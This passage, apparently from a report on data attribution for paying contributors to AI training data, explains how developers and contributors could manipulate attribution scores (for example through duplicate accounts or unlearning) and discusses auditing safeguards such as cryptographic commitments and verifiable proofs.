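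A developer could therefore lower authors' pay unintentionally by training more on their books because the books are good. This is a serious flaw in the payment rule, but the experiment is weak evidence about how much commercial authors would lose. In the version with the largest cut, accuracy at predicting the next character in unseen passages fell by 20 percentage points, a loss few companies would accept to save on royalties.

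The style measure is also lenient, because a model could pass it by overfitting to the 20 books. GPT-4o read each continuation and picked which of those books it sounded most like. Keating and colleagues suspect that overfitting explains some of the lost accuracy. They didn't retrain the model without the authors' books, so the effects of removing those books may have changed too. They plan to test models with 8 to 30 billion weights.

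Developers could also favor particular contributors. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) found that whoever trains a small linear model can often raise chosen examples in the influence ranking with little loss in the model's accuracy.

### Contributors who raise their own scores

When scores decide payment, contributors instead have an incentive to raise them. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) found that a contributor could greatly increase its own payment under a top-k rule by slightly changing its data. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) studied distributed learning, where participants train on their own data and share only model updates. It found that one participant could inflate its measured contribution without lowering the model's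 accuracy.

A contributor can gain by using several accounts, even without altering any text. In the earlier repair manual example, suppose a publisher owns one of the two websites and a rival owns the other. The publisher could upload a second copy from another account. Suppose instead that the model needs both the publisher's data and the rival's. The publisher could then split its data between two accounts, each holding a half that the model needs.

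The table includes the Banzhaf value, which averages a contributor's effect over every subset of the others, with equal weight for each subset.

| Case | Removal effect of each publisher account | Publisher's total Shapley value | Publisher's total Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either copy is enough, one account | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The publisher adds a copy | 0 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Both contributors are necessary, one account | −1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
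| The publisher splits its data | −1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The publisher's Shapley value rises from 1/2 to 2/3 in both cases, although the model is no better. With nine accounts, the value would reach 9/10. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) gives the same figures for a seller who copies its data once. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) proved that one extra copy never lowers the copier's total Shapley value if data has diminishing returns and copies add nothing new.

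Under removal effects, a contributor can earn more credit by splitting its data between accounts, but not by copying it. Each half of the publisher's data has a removal effect of −1, so splitting doubles the total. Copying can still help a contributor avoid blame for a harmful document, because removing either account leaves the other account's copy in place.

Han and colleagues showed that one extra copy leaves the copier's total Banzhaf value unchanged, as in the table. But adding an account still increases the publisher's share if the developer divides a fixed sum in proportion to the values. The rival's Banzhaf value falls from 1/2 to 1/4 in both cases, so the publisher's share of the sum rises to 2/3.

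An auditor who knows that both accounts belong to the publisher can treat them as one contributor, which restores all the original values. Otherwise, the auditor can look for similar documents. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) groups near-identical submissions and calculates values for the groups instead of the accounts. In simulated classification tasks, copying raised a contributor's Shapley payment to 1.74 times the honest amount, and grouping reduced it to 0.96 times.

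Searching for matching documents doesn't catch a contributor who divides different documents between accounts. The auditor would need account records, licenses or other evidence of ownership. Burnat and Davidson also proved that no rule can both pay every account its exact Shapley value and always prevent contributors from gaining by opening more accounts.

### Safeguards

The developer and contributors could agree on the attribution method, the payment rule and the checkpoint before anyone sees a score. This would stop either side from choosing whichever method favors it. That temptation is real, since four rankings of OLMo 2's source models produced four different sets. The developer could also publish cryptographic commitments, short codes that would no longer match the data or weights if anyone changed them.

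*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes ways for a developer to give an outsider convincing evidence of which data produced a set of weights. One method commits the developer to a random seed in advance. Another uses the fact that models temporarily overfit to data they have just seen. In experiments, these checks caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat.

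But such checks wouldn't have protected the authors in the experiment with 20 books, because the auditor already had the right data and weights. Auditing the checkpoint from before the further training would have given the authors their 72 cents, but users would be paying for a different model from the one audited. An auditor could also train its own stand-in model and score that, because the developer's later training couldn't alter it. Zhang and colleagues didn't test stand-ins for this purpose, and a stand-in would miss any real change in influence from the later training.

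Combining methods helps only if they don't share a weakness. Averaging the TRAK and LoGra payments after the unlearning would give the authors 43 cents, still 40% less than before. Scores from methods that scale all gradients to the same length, such as TrackStar, should be harder to shift this way, but these methods discard information about the size of effects. Keating and colleagues leave defenses to future work, so it is unknown how well any combination would work.

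An auditor could also report a range for each score. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) develops ranges that provably hold when the training data changes slightly. A simple version of this method couldn't guarantee the order of any pair of examples in a deep network. Even a better version wouldn't by itself cover changes to how the developer trains the model.

Sealed access would let outsiders check an audit without seeing the data or weights. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a protocol in which the developer publishes commitments to both, with a cryptographic proof that training on the data produced the weights. The developer can then calculate whatever an auditor asks for and prove that the calculation was correct. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), proving how a model was trained is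 much harder than proving that it gave a certain output, and researchers are only beginning to build prototypes. Even a proof that a score was calculated correctly doesn't show that the score is reliable.

Retraining the model is the most direct way to check the scores. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) considers a developer who calculates the scores correctly, then halves them all to save money. An outsider could retrain on random subsets of the data and measure how badly the halved scores predict the results, but wouldn't know how accurate the best possible scores would have been. The paper's protocol checks how far the reported scores are from the best ones. It requires the outsider to do on the order of 1/ε² training runs, regardless of the dataset's size, where ε is the extra prediction error the outsider will tolerate.

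This mathematical guarantee protects large contributors much better than small ones. Suppose a contributor's data changes the behavior measure by 0.02, but the developer reports no effect. If each contributor is in half of the random subsets, this false report adds only 0.02²/4, or 0.0001, to the average squared error. Detecting it would take on the order of 100 million training runs. A small contributor would do better to ask the auditor to remove its data specifically and retrain the model, including any later training stages, though the data's effect may still be too small to distinguish from chance.
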